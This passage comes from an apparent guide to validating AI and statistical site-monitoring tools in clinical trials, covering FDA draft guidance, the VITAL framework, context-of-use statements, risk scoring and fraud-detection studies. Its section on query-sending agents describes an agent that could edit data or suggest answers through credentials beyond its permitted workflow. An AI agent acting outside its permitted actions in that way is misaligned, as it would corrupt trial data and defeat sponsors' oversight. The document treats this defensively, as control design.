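In the agency's manufacturing example, the model has a similar role but a different scope. A camera system inspects every vial of an injectable, Drug B, and the model detects vials with the wrong volume. The model does not decide alone, because staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials before releasing each batch. Drug A's participants have no such second check. Sampling gives staff a chance to notice if the model misjudges a whole batch, but they could easily miss a single badly filled vial.

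Suppose a physician had to review every low-risk rating for Drug A and could keep any patient in hospital. The description of the model's role would stay the same, but its scope would shrink. The sponsor would also need different evidence, because the FDA wants sponsors to evaluate the human-AI team, and not only the model, when a person takes part in the decision. Similarly, the site-ranking tool's role is to order 200 sites by the likelihood of a serious problem, but its scope depends on whether the ranking is used to prompt phone calls, cancel visits or drop data.

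The two steps leave practical gaps. The Drug A example does not specify who reads the model's output or what happens to a participant whose laboratory values are missing.

### The context-of-use statement in VITAL

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) fills several of these gaps. Its framework, Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence, has four layers: define the context and risk, establish basic controls, test the agent's behaviour, and document the evidence. The first layer produces a context-of-use and risk statement. This covers the users and their workflow, the system's objectives and surrounding systems, the data it may use, the decisions it influences, the actions it must not take, when to escalate, and what the sponsor assumes about human oversight.

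The main things VITAL's version adds to the FDA's two steps are users, prohibitions and escalation points. The FDA's version is stronger on stating the question explicitly and on describing the other evidence that people will use alongside the model. Neither version limits the age of the data, although one of VITAL's examples shows why a limit is needed. In that example, on site selection, one component may read the protocol correctly and another may retrieve correct enrolment histories, yet the ranking is misleading because the information passed between them left out how recent the data were.

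The authors work for AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the University of California, Irvine, and IQVIA, which runs trials for other companies. AstraZeneca supported the project, a collaboration with IQVIA and NVIDIA. All three companies stand to gain if sponsors and regulators accept agents in drug development. The only competing interest declared is that two authors work for AstraZeneca as employees of a contractor, TekSystems. Two of the four worked examples, including site selection, come from AstraZeneca's systems, and the company has not released their code or data.

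Burugupalli and colleagues built the framework by analysing 113 sources, comparing seven groups of regulations and standards, and interviewing 18 specialists between January and March 2026, then refined it in workshops. Of the 113 sources, 98 dealt with model drift and continuous learning, but only five dealt with limits on autonomy and approval gates, so the advice on prohibited actions and escalation has little published research behind it. The team has not yet tested whether the framework works, but plans a 12-to-18-month study of three to five systems at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. The study may measure whether independent assessors reach the same risk rating. For now, a sponsor can use the VITAL statement as a checklist of what to write down, which requires less proof than the framework's scoring method.

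### The fields

Combining the two sources with the duties in E6(R3) gives eleven fields.

The question the tool is meant to answer should specify a decision and define the problem in terms someone can check. "Which sites are risky?" does neither. If the question refers to a "serious problem" without defining it, the term could cover both an invented blood pressure and a late form, and a tool that finds only late forms would score well. The definition should also exclude problems that the data cannot show.

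**Users and training.** The statement should identify users by job role, because "the study team" could mean forty people. The sponsor should assign qualified people to each activity (clause 3.4 of EMA's text) and keep a record of each authorised user (clause 3.16.1(x)(iii)). Individual names belong in that record, so that the statement does not need a new version when someone resigns. The training entry should describe what users must be able to do, such as recognise when the tool has produced a ranking from incomplete data.

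**Trial, population and sites.** This field sets the limits within which the sponsor's evidence applies. If the sponsor adds twenty children's clinics halfway through an adult trial, normal pulse and blood pressure values will differ at those clinics, and the tool may rank well-run clinics as ones with problems.

**Permitted data and their freshness.** The statement needs separate limits on the age of a data extract and on the delay between a visit and its entry in the trial database. An extract that is an hour old may still contain nothing recent from a site that enters its visits three weeks late.

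Users need to know whether the tool's output is a rank, a score or a probability. A rank only shows how a site compares with the others. A top 20 list drawn from 200 sites will name 20 sites even if all 200 are sound, and it will leave out at least 20 troubled sites if 40 are in trouble.

The statement of intended use should list every action the tool's output may inform, such as phoning a site or requesting a document. It should also include a sentence ruling out all other actions, because people will otherwise assume that unlisted ones are allowed.

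The statement should tell users what other evidence to consult before they act on the tool's output, and that evidence should be independent of the tool. If a site's rate of adverse event reports feeds into the tool's score, a low rate on another dashboard does not confirm the score, because the score is already partly based on that rate.

**Prohibited uses.** Prohibitions are useful when they cover things a reasonable colleague might be tempted to do. For example, a manager with a tight travel budget may see a chance to save money by cutting visits to the 180 low-ranked sites.

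The statement should specify the **conditions in which nobody should rely on the tool**. Unlike prohibited uses, which are always wrong, these conditions come and go, so the user must be able to recognise them before opening the list. A user can check a condition such as "when fewer than 190 sites appear in the extract", whereas "when data quality is poor" is a matter of opinion.

Each escalation point needs a trigger, a recipient and a time limit. Under clause 3.12.2, the sponsor should notify the regulator, the ethics committee or both of serious noncompliance, as the applicable rules require. A monitor who suspects serious noncompliance therefore cannot wait until the next weekly meeting to report it.

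The statement of intended use should have an owner at the sponsor who has the authority to suspend the tool. It also needs its own version number, separate from the software's, because either the use or the software can change without the other.

### A full statement for the invented tool

The trial, the tool and every figure in this statement are invented. The trial compares a new tablet with placebo in 3,000 adults with type 2 diabetes, and neither participants nor site staff know who receives which. The primary endpoint is the change in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. A monitor visits each of the 200 sites every 12 weeks, and the budget allows three extra visits a week.

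| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which sites should the central monitor look into first this week, because they are the most likely to have a serious data or conduct problem? "Serious problem" means one of four things that source records or a visit could confirm: enrolment of ineligible people; failure to report serious adverse events; invention or alteration of data; missing HbA1c tests in more than 10% of the participants due for one. |
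| Users and training | The trial's central monitor and one deputy. Both have worked through ten practice rankings and recognised the two with incomplete data. Other staff see the monitor's conclusions, not the list. |
| Trial, population and sites | This trial only, under protocol version 3: adults with type 2 diabetes at 200 sites in 15 countries. |
| Permitted data and freshness | Site-entered data, visit dates, adverse event reports, open queries and key risk indicators, from an extract no more than 24 hours old at the Monday run. Central laboratory file no more than seven days old. No treatment codes, no HbA1c or glucose results after the first dose, no participant names. |
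| Form of the output | A list of sites with rank, score from 0 to 1, the three indicators that raised the score most, and the date of the site's latest entry. The score orders the sites and is not a probability. The list shows no values for individual participants. |
| Decisions it may inform | Which of the top 20 sites to phone, which documents to request from them, and whether to propose an extra visit. The central monitor decides on calls and documents, and the clinical operations lead on visits. The tool may inform no other decision. |
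| Other evidence | The site's last visit report, its open issues and a conversation with its assigned monitor. Each week the central monitor also reviews five sites picked at random from outside the top 20. Routine visits continue at every site and cover consent and drug storage. |
| Prohibited uses | Cancelling, shortening or postponing a routine visit. Excluding a site or participant from the analysis. Closing a site or withholding payment. Judging individual staff. Treating a low rank as proof that a site is sound. |
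| Do not rely on it | For the whole list: when fewer than 190 sites appear in the extract, or when either data source is too old. For one site: when it has fewer than five participants, has entered nothing for 21 days although visits were due, or switched to a new protocol version in the past two weeks. The monitor then uses the key risk indicators alone. |
| Escalation points | Possible harm to a participant: the medical monitor, the same day. Suspected invention of data: the quality lead, within one working day and before anyone phones the site. Three weeks in a row in the top 20 without an explanation: the clinical operations lead. A list that looks wrong as a whole: the owner, at once. |
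| Owner and version | Head of central monitoring, who can suspend the tool. Statement version 1.0, for software version 2.1. Review every six months and before any change to the software, data sources, protocol or permitted decisions. |

Some of these entries involve trade-offs. Leaving out HbA1c results after the first dose protects the blinding, because a sharp fall would suggest who takes the drug. Without those results, the tool can detect a missing HbA1c test but not a suspicious result. A central laboratory measures HbA1c, so site staff cannot make up a number, but they could send one person's blood under another's name. The sponsor would need a statistician outside the monitoring team to look for that.

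The five random reviews are a slow way to find trouble. In the earlier figures, two of the ten troubled sites ranked outside the top 20. Each of the 180 sites outside the top 20 has a 5 in 180 chance of review in a given week, so the monitor can expect to find one of the two about every 18 weeks, even if every review reveals the problem. The random reviews help to estimate how much the tool misses. Routine visits reach every site within 12 weeks, so the statement prohibits cancelling them.

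### The vague version

On its own, "The tool supports risk-based monitoring" is too vague a statement of intended use. It is true of the invented tool, but it would also be true of a tool that the sponsor used to cancel half its monitoring visits.

| Situation | "Supports risk-based monitoring" | Full statement |
|---|---|---|
| A tester must decide what counts as a correct flag | Any irregularity will do, including late forms | One of four problems, with confirmation from records or a visit |
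| A tester must choose how far down the list to look | Top 5 and top 50 are equally defensible | Top 20, because the monitor acts on those |
| A tester wants to try faulty inputs | No limits exist to test against | Try 185 sites, an eight-day-old laboratory file and a site that has stopped entering data |
| A tester wants to include the user | No user to include | Give a trained monitor the list together with the visit reports and open issues |
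| A manager cancels the visit to the site in 180th place | Permitted, since fewer visits to low-risk sites are a normal part of risk-based monitoring | Prohibited |
| A statistician drops the top 20 sites from the analysis | Open to argument | Prohibited |
| Another team borrows the tool for a cancer trial | Permitted | Not covered until that trial has its own statement |

The tool cannot fail a test against the vague sentence, because no result could contradict it. The sponsor will later have to set acceptance criteria, and a criterion such as "eight of ten troubled sites in the top 20" is meaningful only after the statement has defined a troubled site and explained the number 20. An auditor also could not tell whether anyone had departed from the intended use, because the vague sentence sets no limits on it.

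The vague sentence can also hide a disagreement. The vendor may have designed the ranking to prompt phone calls while the operations team expects to save on travel, and both would sign the vague sentence. They would have to settle the matter before go-live if they were given the full statement.

### A safety-signal tool and an agent that sends queries

The same fields work for other tools, but the entries differ considerably. This table covers two hypothetical tools from the same diabetes trial.

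| Field | Safety-signal tool | Agent that queries sites |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which types of adverse event should a safety physician investigate this week, because they occur more often than expected? | Which missing or inconsistent entries should a site explain? |
| Users | Safety physician and safety statistician | Data manager, who supervises it; site staff, who receive its messages |
| Permitted data | Adverse event reports and laboratory results, without treatment codes | Trial database, protocol and past queries, with no right to edit |
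| Output | Event types with observed and expected rates, and links to the case reports | A message to the site, built from approved templates |
| Decisions | Which event types to investigate | Whether to send a query of an approved type, up to five per site per week |
| Prohibited uses | Dismissing a safety signal; delaying the report of an individual case | Changing data; suggesting the answer; closing its own queries |
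| Escalation | Possible danger to participants: the medical lead, the same day | A reply that mentions harm to a participant: the site's monitor and the safety physician, at once |

The most dangerous misuse of the safety tool is to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. Under clause 3.13.2(b) of EMA's text, the sponsor should send regulators expedited reports of suspected adverse reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A single case triggers that duty, but the tool compares rates across many participants, so it may show nothing unusual when a report is due. The statement therefore has to exclude decisions about individual cases from the tool's intended use.

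Clause 4.2.1(c) of ICH E6(R3) already covers automated checks that raise queries when someone enters data, and the sponsor should control and document them. Such a check sends the same message every time a date is missing, whereas an agent may choose what to ask and how to word it, so its queries can suggest answers. Under clause 3.16.1(i), the sponsor should not change data that the investigator entered unless the change is justified, documented and agreed with the investigator beforehand. An agent that writes "Please confirm that the blood pressure was 128, not 182" has not changed the data, but a busy coordinator may accept its guess without opening the patient's file. The ban on suggesting answers is meant to prevent this.

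A written ban does not guarantee that software will comply. Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish the actions that an agent's workflow permits from those it could take through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed. An agent logged in with an account that can edit the database can do so even if the statement prohibits it. Each prohibition on the agent should therefore have a matching technical block where possible, and the statement should record that block. The cap on queries also needs a technical block. Even at five queries per site per week, 200 sites could receive 1,000 in total, and sponsors should not burden investigators unnecessarily (3.1.4).

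### Discoveries and outdated statements

A narrow statement still leaves room for useful discoveries. Suppose the central monitor notices that six of the top 20 sites use the same courier and that all six have missing laboratory results, probably because of slow delivery. The statement does not allow the tool to assess couriers, but the monitor can still ask for the delivery records. Those records would justify changing the courier, while the ranking only suggested where to look. If the sponsor wanted the tool to rank couriers every week and planned to drop the lowest-ranked one, that would be a new use outside the statement, with new errors and new people who could be harmed by them.

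The sponsor can explore a new use without approving it first. It can run saved data from earlier weeks through the tool, or produce the new output each week and store it where nobody running the trial can see it. Neither counts as go-live, because the output does not influence the trial.

The other objection is that statements can go out of date within months. Protocols change, countries join, vendors update their software, and regulators publish new guidance, such as the supplement on AI software assurance that Eglovitch reported the FDA was planning. The FDA draft guidance allows for this. In step 7, a sponsor whose evidence falls short may revise the context of use, or add other evidence so that less depends on the model. After a change to the model, the draft calls for repeating some of the assessment, depending on the size and effect of the change.

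In VITAL's supplement, Burugupalli and colleagues recommend recording with each validation decision the system configuration and assumptions it applies to, and the events that would reopen the decision. When such an event occurs, the sponsor reassesses the system and issues a new decision, but keeps the old record so that an inspector can see what people knew at the time. Routine updates to the evidence do not trigger a new decision.

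Controlled revision answers the objection only if it is quick. If approval takes two months and the trial has five months left, people will start using the tool in the new way without telling anyone, and the sponsor will have no evidence to support the new use and no record of it. The planned evaluation of VITAL may provide some evidence on this, because it is intended to check whether trivial changes to a system trigger needless reassessment.

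A sponsor can base the procedure for changing the statement on whether the change narrows or expands the tool's use. The statement's owner could make a same-day change that adds a prohibition or a new condition for not relying on the tool, since every site keeps its routine visits anyway. Wording corrections need only the owner's signature. Adding a permitted decision, a data source or a group of sites should wait for evidence that the tool works in that new use.

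A sponsor that revises the intended use after a disappointing test should check the revision against different data. Suppose the sponsor had planned ten phone calls a week and moved to 20 after a test in which the top 10 sites included only half of the troubled ones. The change is sensible, and it takes more of the monitor's time. But the sponsor chose 20 by looking at the sites in that test, so it needs results from other sites or other trials to show that 20 is enough.

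## Judging how much risk the use carries

Before anyone plans the tests, the sponsor has to judge how much harm a wrong output could do in the decisions that the statement of intended use permits. E6(R3) has no scale for this judgement. The FDA's draft guidance on AI provides a two-factor matrix, and VITAL, the framework for validating AI agents, provides a four-factor formula. A sponsor can apply both to a simple ranking tool.

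### Model influence and decision consequence

Step 3 of the FDA draft defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to an incorrect decision that results in an adverse outcome. The risk therefore depends on how the model is used, and the same model can carry different risks in two trials. Model risk has two components, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, and the agency recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

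The sponsor rates influence and consequence independently. It rates the consequence by looking only at the question, regardless of how anyone uses the model to answer it. In the vial-filling example, a vial of Drug B with too little liquid could cause a medication error, because a nurse cannot draw the labelled amount or combines several vials to make up one dose. The consequence is high, and would be just as high if a human inspector had misjudged the vial. But because staff also sample each batch, the FDA rates the camera model's influence as low. High consequence and low influence give a medium risk. In the Drug A example, where the model alone determines who goes home after dosing, both ratings are high and the use is therefore high-risk.

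The low rating for the vials is debatable, since the camera is the only check on vials outside the sample. The draft does not specify how much other evidence is needed for an influence to count as low. Experts at the sponsor and the agency use their judgement to decide the ratings, so a sponsor should record its reasons along with the result.

For the invented site-ranking tool, the question is which sites the central monitor should look into first this week. A medium rating for influence is defensible because the list determines which 20 sites the monitor considers, but other evidence in the statement helps determine which of them get a call. The random reviews resemble the sampling of vials, but they cover too few of the other sites to lower the influence to low. The consequence is also medium because a site the monitor overlooks could go on enrolling ineligible people, but a routine visit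 will follow within 12 weeks.

Now suppose the sponsor uses the same list to decide which site visits to cancel. A wrong decision could leave a serious problem undiscovered for months, so the consequence is now high. The influence is also high, because nothing else would bring a monitor to the site. The tool's risk therefore rises from medium to high.

### VITAL's formula

Burugupalli and colleagues multiply four numbers:

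R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A is the base risk, which the assessor takes from a ten-step scale of autonomy. If a use falls between two steps, the assessor can assign a half-step.

| Step (A) | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches the protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Shows patterns without ranking them | Points out that visits are frequent |
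| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classifies feasibility risk by thresholds |
| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks possible endpoints |
| 6 | Recommends, adapting to several signals | Ranks sites by staffing, timelines and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings until they close |
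| 9 | Balances competing objectives | Divides monitoring effort by cost, speed and risk |
| 10 | Changes its own decision logic | Updates its own feasibility scoring |

The step should reflect everything the system could do if a control failed. A ranking tool whose account can also create tasks for site staff belongs on step 7, even if the sponsor has never turned on that function.

The other three factors are multipliers:

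| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partially reversible | Difficult to reverse | – |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | – |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility | Direct care or safety-critical action |

Risk is low for a score below 5, moderate from 5 to just under 10, high from 10 to just under 20, very high from 20 to just under 35, and critical above 35. Whatever the score, a use with a patient impact of 1.5 is at least high risk, and one with a patient impact of 3.0 is at least very high risk. If the patient impact is 3.0 and the system is on step 7 or above, the risk is critical.

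Burugupalli and colleagues scored four uses, two of which are close to site ranking. Their site-selection system recommends sites before a trial starts. They put it at step 5.5, with multipliers of 1.0 for reversibility, 1.25 for transparency and 1.0 for patient impact, which gives a moderate score of 6.9. The enrolment-rescue system forecasts recruitment during the trial and proposes remedies, such as opening more sites. They put it at step 6, with 1.25 for all three multipliers, which gives a high score of 11.7.

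The inputs to these scores depend heavily on judgement. The scale gives ranking sites by several operational signals as an example of step 6, yet the site-selection system received 5.5 on the grounds that it does not carry out actions by itself. The enrolment system does not do so either. Enrolment rescue received a patient impact of 1.25 because its remedies may affect who has access to the trial. Site selection received 1.0, although the choice of sites also affects access. With step 6 and a patient impact of 1.25, site selection would score 9.4, just within the upper limit of the moderate range.

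### A half-step from moderate to high

The invented tool fits step 5, because it recommends sites and a person decides whom to call. Reversibility is 1.25. The monitor can phone a site next week instead, but nobody can recover the weeks in which a problem went on. Transparency is also 1.25, because the list shows the three indicators that raised each score most but not how the model combined them. Patient impact is indirect, so it is 1.25 as well:

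5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 9.8 (moderate)

Another assessor could reasonably object to step 5. The tool combines several signals, and its recommendations change as these change, which sounds more like step 6. Suppose the two assessors settle on a half-step:

5.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 10.7 (high)

In VITAL's examples, the use with the higher risk rating calls for more evidence. For site selection, rated moderate, the evidence consists mainly of comparisons with past site choices, structured review by operations experts, and checks that the ranking stays stable when data are missing or someone changes the weights. For enrolment rescue, rated high, VITAL also calls for testing on past periods, rates of false and missed alerts, results by site and subgroup, and repeated runs. It also includes limits on the age and completeness of the data, and a record of each recommendation that staff rejected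 or overrode.

For the invented tool, the moderate package could be mostly experienced monitors confirming that the ranking looks sensible. The high package would have the sponsor run the tool on earlier weeks and count the troubled sites it missed. Some of this difference comes from the jobs rather than the risk class, since a forecast is easier to check against later events than a choice of sites is. For the same reason, a sponsor should count missed sites for a weekly ranking even if the score stays at 9.8, because the intended use depends on finding those sites, and half a step on the autonomy scale has little to do with that.

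The cancelled visits are a clearer case. Reversibility rises to 1.5, because nobody can make up for months without a visit. Patient impact arguably rises to 1.5 too, because visits are one way the sponsor confirms that a site enrols only eligible people. The score at step 5 is 14.1, so the use is high-risk under both methods, regardless of the argument about the half-step.

### When the minimum class overrides the arithmetic

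A second invented tool, for safety triage, sorts incoming adverse event reports into the order in which a safety physician should read them. It recommends an order, so it is on step 5. It cannot close or hide a report and the physician can change the order at any time, which makes reversibility 1.0. It shows which words raised a report's priority but not how it weighed them, so transparency is 1.25. If a report of a life-threatening reaction lands at the bottom, other participants may take their next dose before anyone reads it. The assessor therefore treats the sorting as safety-critical and assigns 3.0:

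5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 3.0 = 18.8 (high)

A patient impact of 3.0 sets a minimum class of very high, which overrides the score. If the vendor later lets the tool close reports that it rates as trivial, the tool moves to step 7 and reversibility becomes 1.25. The score is then 32.8, which falls in the very high class, but the minimum-class rule raises the class to critical.

The formula needs these minimums because autonomy can change the score more than the three multipliers combined. The autonomy scale runs from 1 to 10, while the multipliers together can raise a score by a factor of at most 6.75. A system that only looks up doses in the protocol is at step 1, so even with the highest multipliers it would score 6.75, which is rated moderate, although a wrong dose could kill someone.

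The minimums also make the rating depend heavily on how the assessor classifies a tool's effect on patients. If the assessor had called the triage tool's effect indirect, the score would have been 7.8, or moderate, and no minimum would have applied. The multiplier has only one value between indirect and safety-critical, and it concerns eligibility, so a safety tool has no intermediate option. A physician should classify the effect, and the record should include the reason.

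### How much weight the number can bear

Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and acknowledge that they did not derive them from data. To see how much the values matter, they recalculated their four scores with two other sets. Larger multipliers (1.35 and 1.55 in place of 1.25 and 1.5) did not change any use's class. Smaller ones (1.1 and 1.25, with 2.0 in place of 3.0) moved every use except site selection down a class. Enrolment rescue and an agent that analyses diseases and their treatments fell from high to moderate, and a system that compares trial designs fell from very high to high.

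Part of this result was predictable, because smaller multipliers lower nearly every score while the limits between the classes stay the same. A sponsor that lowered the limits as well would see fewer changes of class. But the multipliers also affect which of two tools looks riskier, whatever the limits are. Enrolment rescue scored higher than the disease-analysis agent with the original multipliers (11.7 against 10.0) and lower with the smaller ones (8.0 against 8.8).

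Applying the same three sets to the invented ranking tool gives these results:

| Multipliers | Step 5 | Step 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 6.7, moderate | 7.3, moderate |
| Original | 9.8, moderate | 10.7, high |
| Larger | 12.3, high | 13.5, high |

The half-step changes the class only with the original values. With the others, the assessors' argument would not have affected the class, because the choice of multipliers, which nobody has tested against real failures, would have determined it.

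Multiplying the four factors is also questionable. It treats them as separable, so poor transparency raises the score by the same percentage whatever the other factors are. Burugupalli and colleagues concede that the factors may interact, for example because an opaque output matters more when the action is hard to undo than when it is only advice. The formula also treats the steps of the autonomy scale as quantities, although they are only ranks. It therefore assumes, without evidence, that step 10 is twice as dangerous as step 5.

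A rough score can still be worth recording. Two people who disagree about whether a tool is "fairly risky" may never find out why, but if one has scored its autonomy 5 and the other 6, they know what to discuss. A written score also helps the sponsor see what changed when a vendor adds a function and choose which of twenty tools to examine first. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the four uses were the same with all three sets of multipliers, so the formula seems better at identifying the extremes than at ranking the uses in between. The FDA's matrix is no more exact, because its ratings rest on similar judgements, although the lack of decimals makes them look less precise.

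A sponsor that uses the formula should fix the multipliers and class limits before it scores any tool. Otherwise, a team in a hurry can adjust them until its tool comes out as moderate. The sponsor should tie the minimum classes to the descriptions, such as "safety-critical action", because a rule tied to the number 3.0 would stop applying if somebody changed that number to 2.0. If a half-step either way would change the class, the sponsor should use the higher class or explain in writing why the lower one is enough.

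### Starting from the critical-to-quality factors

Neither method specifies which harms a sponsor should consider. For a clinical trial, the sponsor should derive them from the critical-to-quality factors, which it should identify in advance under Principle 6.2 of ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026). For each factor, the sponsor can work out how a wrong output could damage it. In the diabetes trial, each of the four serious problems in the statement of intended use damages one of these factors, such as the completeness of the HbA1c tests. The worst plausible damage then determines the decision consequence in the FDA's matrix and informs the patient impact in VITAL's formula.

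This exercise reveals a gap in VITAL, whose levels of patient impact describe harm to people, whereas E6(R3) gives equal attention to the reliability of the results. After the last participant has finished, for example, a tool might recommend which HbA1c results to leave out of the analysis. It can no longer harm anyone in the trial, so its patient impact could be as low as 1.0. With step 5 and 1.25 for each of the other two multipliers, it would score 7.8, or moderate. Yet it could make an ineffective drug look effective, which would be a high consequence on the FDA's matrix. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest replacing patient impact with a different measure of consequence in fields such as financial reporting. A trial sponsor could similarly rate the effect on participants and the effect on the results separately, and use the higher value.

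Under clause 3.10.1.2, the sponsor should also consider how likely the harm is and how easily somebody would detect it. Neither the FDA's method nor VITAL has a separate factor for likelihood. The FDA includes it in the consequence, and VITAL leaves it out of the formula. Detection is part of VITAL's reversibility factor, while the FDA mentions it only as something other risk tools include. A sponsor using either method therefore still needs a sentence on likelihood and another on detection.

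### Human review and the initial rating

Clause 3.10.1.2 also covers existing controls. VITAL assesses risk both before and after controls, so that a sponsor does not judge the risk to be low just because a monitor reviews every ranking. The initial risk, before any controls, determines how much evidence the sponsor collects. The residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place, and the sponsor has to decide whether it is acceptable.

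The order matters because human review may not work. In VITAL's supplement, Burugupalli and colleagues list automation bias, workload, missing information and badly placed approval steps among the things that can weaken it. They regard review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. The sponsor can test whether review works, but the initial risk rating determines how much testing there will be. If the sponsor lowers that rating because it assumes review works, it may never collect the evidence that would prove it wrong.

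A small change to the score is enough for this to happen. Suppose the sponsor of the invented trial assumes that the monitor's review removes any plausible effect on patients, and reduces that multiplier from 1.25 to 1.0. The score falls to 7.8 at step 5 and 8.6 at step 5.5. Both are moderate, so the dispute about the half-step no longer affects the rating, although nobody has checked whether the monitor catches any errors. The monitor could not catch the most serious ones anyway, because they review only the top 20 sites and would not see troubled sites ranked lower.

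VITAL's scores partly mix the two assessments. VITAL gave the site-selection system the lowest value for reversibility because people can review, revise or reject its rankings before a site opens. A sponsor can separate the assessments more strictly by considering the software's limits in the initial rating and leaving people's ability to notice errors to the residual rating. For the invented ranking tool, the initial rating would reflect that it cannot phone a site or cancel a visit, whoever is reviewing it, while the expectation that the monitor will recognise a bad ranking would affect only the residual rating.

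In the FDA's vial example, sampling lowers the rating from the start because staff measure the volume themselves, without relying on the camera. A reviewer who reads only the model's output adds no independent evidence. Under the FDA's definition, a person therefore reduces the model's influence only by using other information in the decision, such as the site's last visit report.

VITAL's minimum record of a validation decision includes the remaining risks, the reasons for accepting them and the conditions on which acceptance depends. VITAL has no separate formula for residual risk. For the invented tool, the entry could read: "In testing, two of ten troubled sites ranked outside the top 20. Each would have its next routine visit within 12 weeks. The head of central monitoring accepts this delay as long as routine visits continue at every site." Under that condition, the sponsor would have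 to reassess the risk before agreeing to fewer visits, for example after a cut to the travel budget.

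## How well these tools have performed

In the invented test, eight of the ten troubled sites ranked in the top 20. Published studies give some idea of how realistic that result is. They support three claims: that a tool flagged sites where people then confirmed a problem, that it did so earlier than the existing checks, and that using it improved the trial. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Most of the studies tested statistical methods, and far fewer tested trained models or language models.

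Three measures recur in these studies. Sensitivity is the share of sites with problems that the tool flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of sites without problems that it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the invented test, sensitivity is 80%, the false-alarm rate is about 6% (12 of 190 sites without problems) and precision is 40%. Precision depends heavily on the share of sites with problems. If only two of the 200 sites had problems, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 11%.

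### From single tests to a site score

Central statistical monitoring begins with simple comparisons. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a site where patients have a mean temperature of 35.5 °C, against 36.9 °C across the trial. Sites can differ for harmless reasons, so the software uses mixed-effects models, which estimate the normal spread between sites and compare each site with it. The software runs one to eight tests on each variable, regardless of clinical importance, and typically produces at least 500 p-values per site.

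The simplified formula given earlier merges these into a weighted geometric mean, which is not itself a p-value. At a site with nothing unusual, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their geometric mean settles near 0.37. With 500 independent tests, a mean of 0.30 would be more than four standard deviations from what chance predicts, although a single p-value of 0.30 is unremarkable. Real tests overlap, since a site with high systolic blood pressure usually has high diastolic pressure too, and this makes low means more common. The software therefore gives less weight to highly correlated tests and uses resampling to estimate P, the probability of a mean that low by chance. The final data inconsistency score is:

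DIS = −log₁₀ P

A higher score marks a more unusual site, the reverse of the simplified version. A score of 1.3 corresponds to a P of 0.05, and a score of 4 corresponds to a P of 0.0001. The software flags sites above 1.3 without correcting for the number of sites, because its developers would rather flag too many sites than too few.

### Known fraud and planted errors

The clearest test of this score used a trial with a proven fraud. ESPS2 tested two drugs for preventing strokes in 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. The fraudulent centre enrolled 438 people, most of whom were real patients who never received the trial drugs. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes how an analyst ran 838 tests on each centre without knowing which one was fraudulent or what it had done. Five centres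 scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one had the second-highest score, 4.14. Its laboratory results and vital signs varied far too little, and it had reported no adverse events except serious ones.

The centre ranked first had done nothing wrong. Its patients were older and sicker than those at other centres, which explained all of its unusual data. The other three centres would have needed a closer look.

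The team also reran the analysis on earlier versions of the data. The fraudulent centre first scored above 1.3 with the data available on 7 May 1991, when it had supplied about a quarter of its eventual total. The trial's own staff became suspicious enough to order a detailed statistical check in June 1992, and blood tests confirmed the fraud a year later. The score could therefore have prompted suspicion 13 months earlier, although the centre ranked only fourth then and someone would still have had to prove the fraud. Earlier detection would probably not have changed the trial's conclusions, because excluding the centre did not materially change the results.

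This was one large, crude fraud in data that staff had already cleaned. Several of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which sells the software. Van den Bor and colleagues had also found the centre with a simpler procedure that used only baseline data. The approach compares sites with one another, so it may miss faults that many sites share. De Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss a fault that affects more than about 20% of the data, such as a widespread misreading of the protocol.

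Older studies produced mixed results. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports from searches up to August 2018. Of the 21 that assessed how well a method worked, nine had no information on whether the flagged sites had problems. In two studies, researchers invented data with the help of physicians and planted it in real trial datasets to test a method. One method found six of the seven fabricating sites in its best scenario, and the other found one of three. The more successful method's highest precision was 27%, with three correct flags out of 11.

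One reviewed study, by Pogue and colleagues, came closer to a trained model. They built risk scores using data from the POISE trial, in which monitors had confirmed fabrication at some sites. Several versions had both a sensitivity and a specificity (the share of sound sites left unflagged) above 80%. One version also had a low false-alarm rate in another trial, HOPE, where it wrongly flagged only two of 180 sites. But HOPE had no known fabrication, so this result does not show whether the model would detect fraud in a new trial.

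Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method yet told good sites from bad reliably enough to justify wider adoption. One of the most informative studies since then concerns sites that report too few adverse events.

### Three companies test the same tool

The tool is simaerep, a free software package that began at Roche. It uses resampling rather than a trained model. For each site, it picks a point in the visit schedule that most patients have reached and calculates the average number of adverse events per patient up to that point. It repeatedly draws random groups of patients from the whole trial and counts how often a group's average is as low as the site's. If this happens in only 1% of draws, the site's low count is unlikely to be due to chance.

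*An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* (Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues, 2024) reported separate tests by Roche, Boehringer Ingelheim and Merck. Roche and Boehringer simulated trials and removed some adverse events at selected sites. Merck used past trials in which staff had recorded protocol deviations related to adverse events.

| Test | Share of events missing at affected sites | Affected sites found | Sound sites flagged |
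|---|---|---|---|
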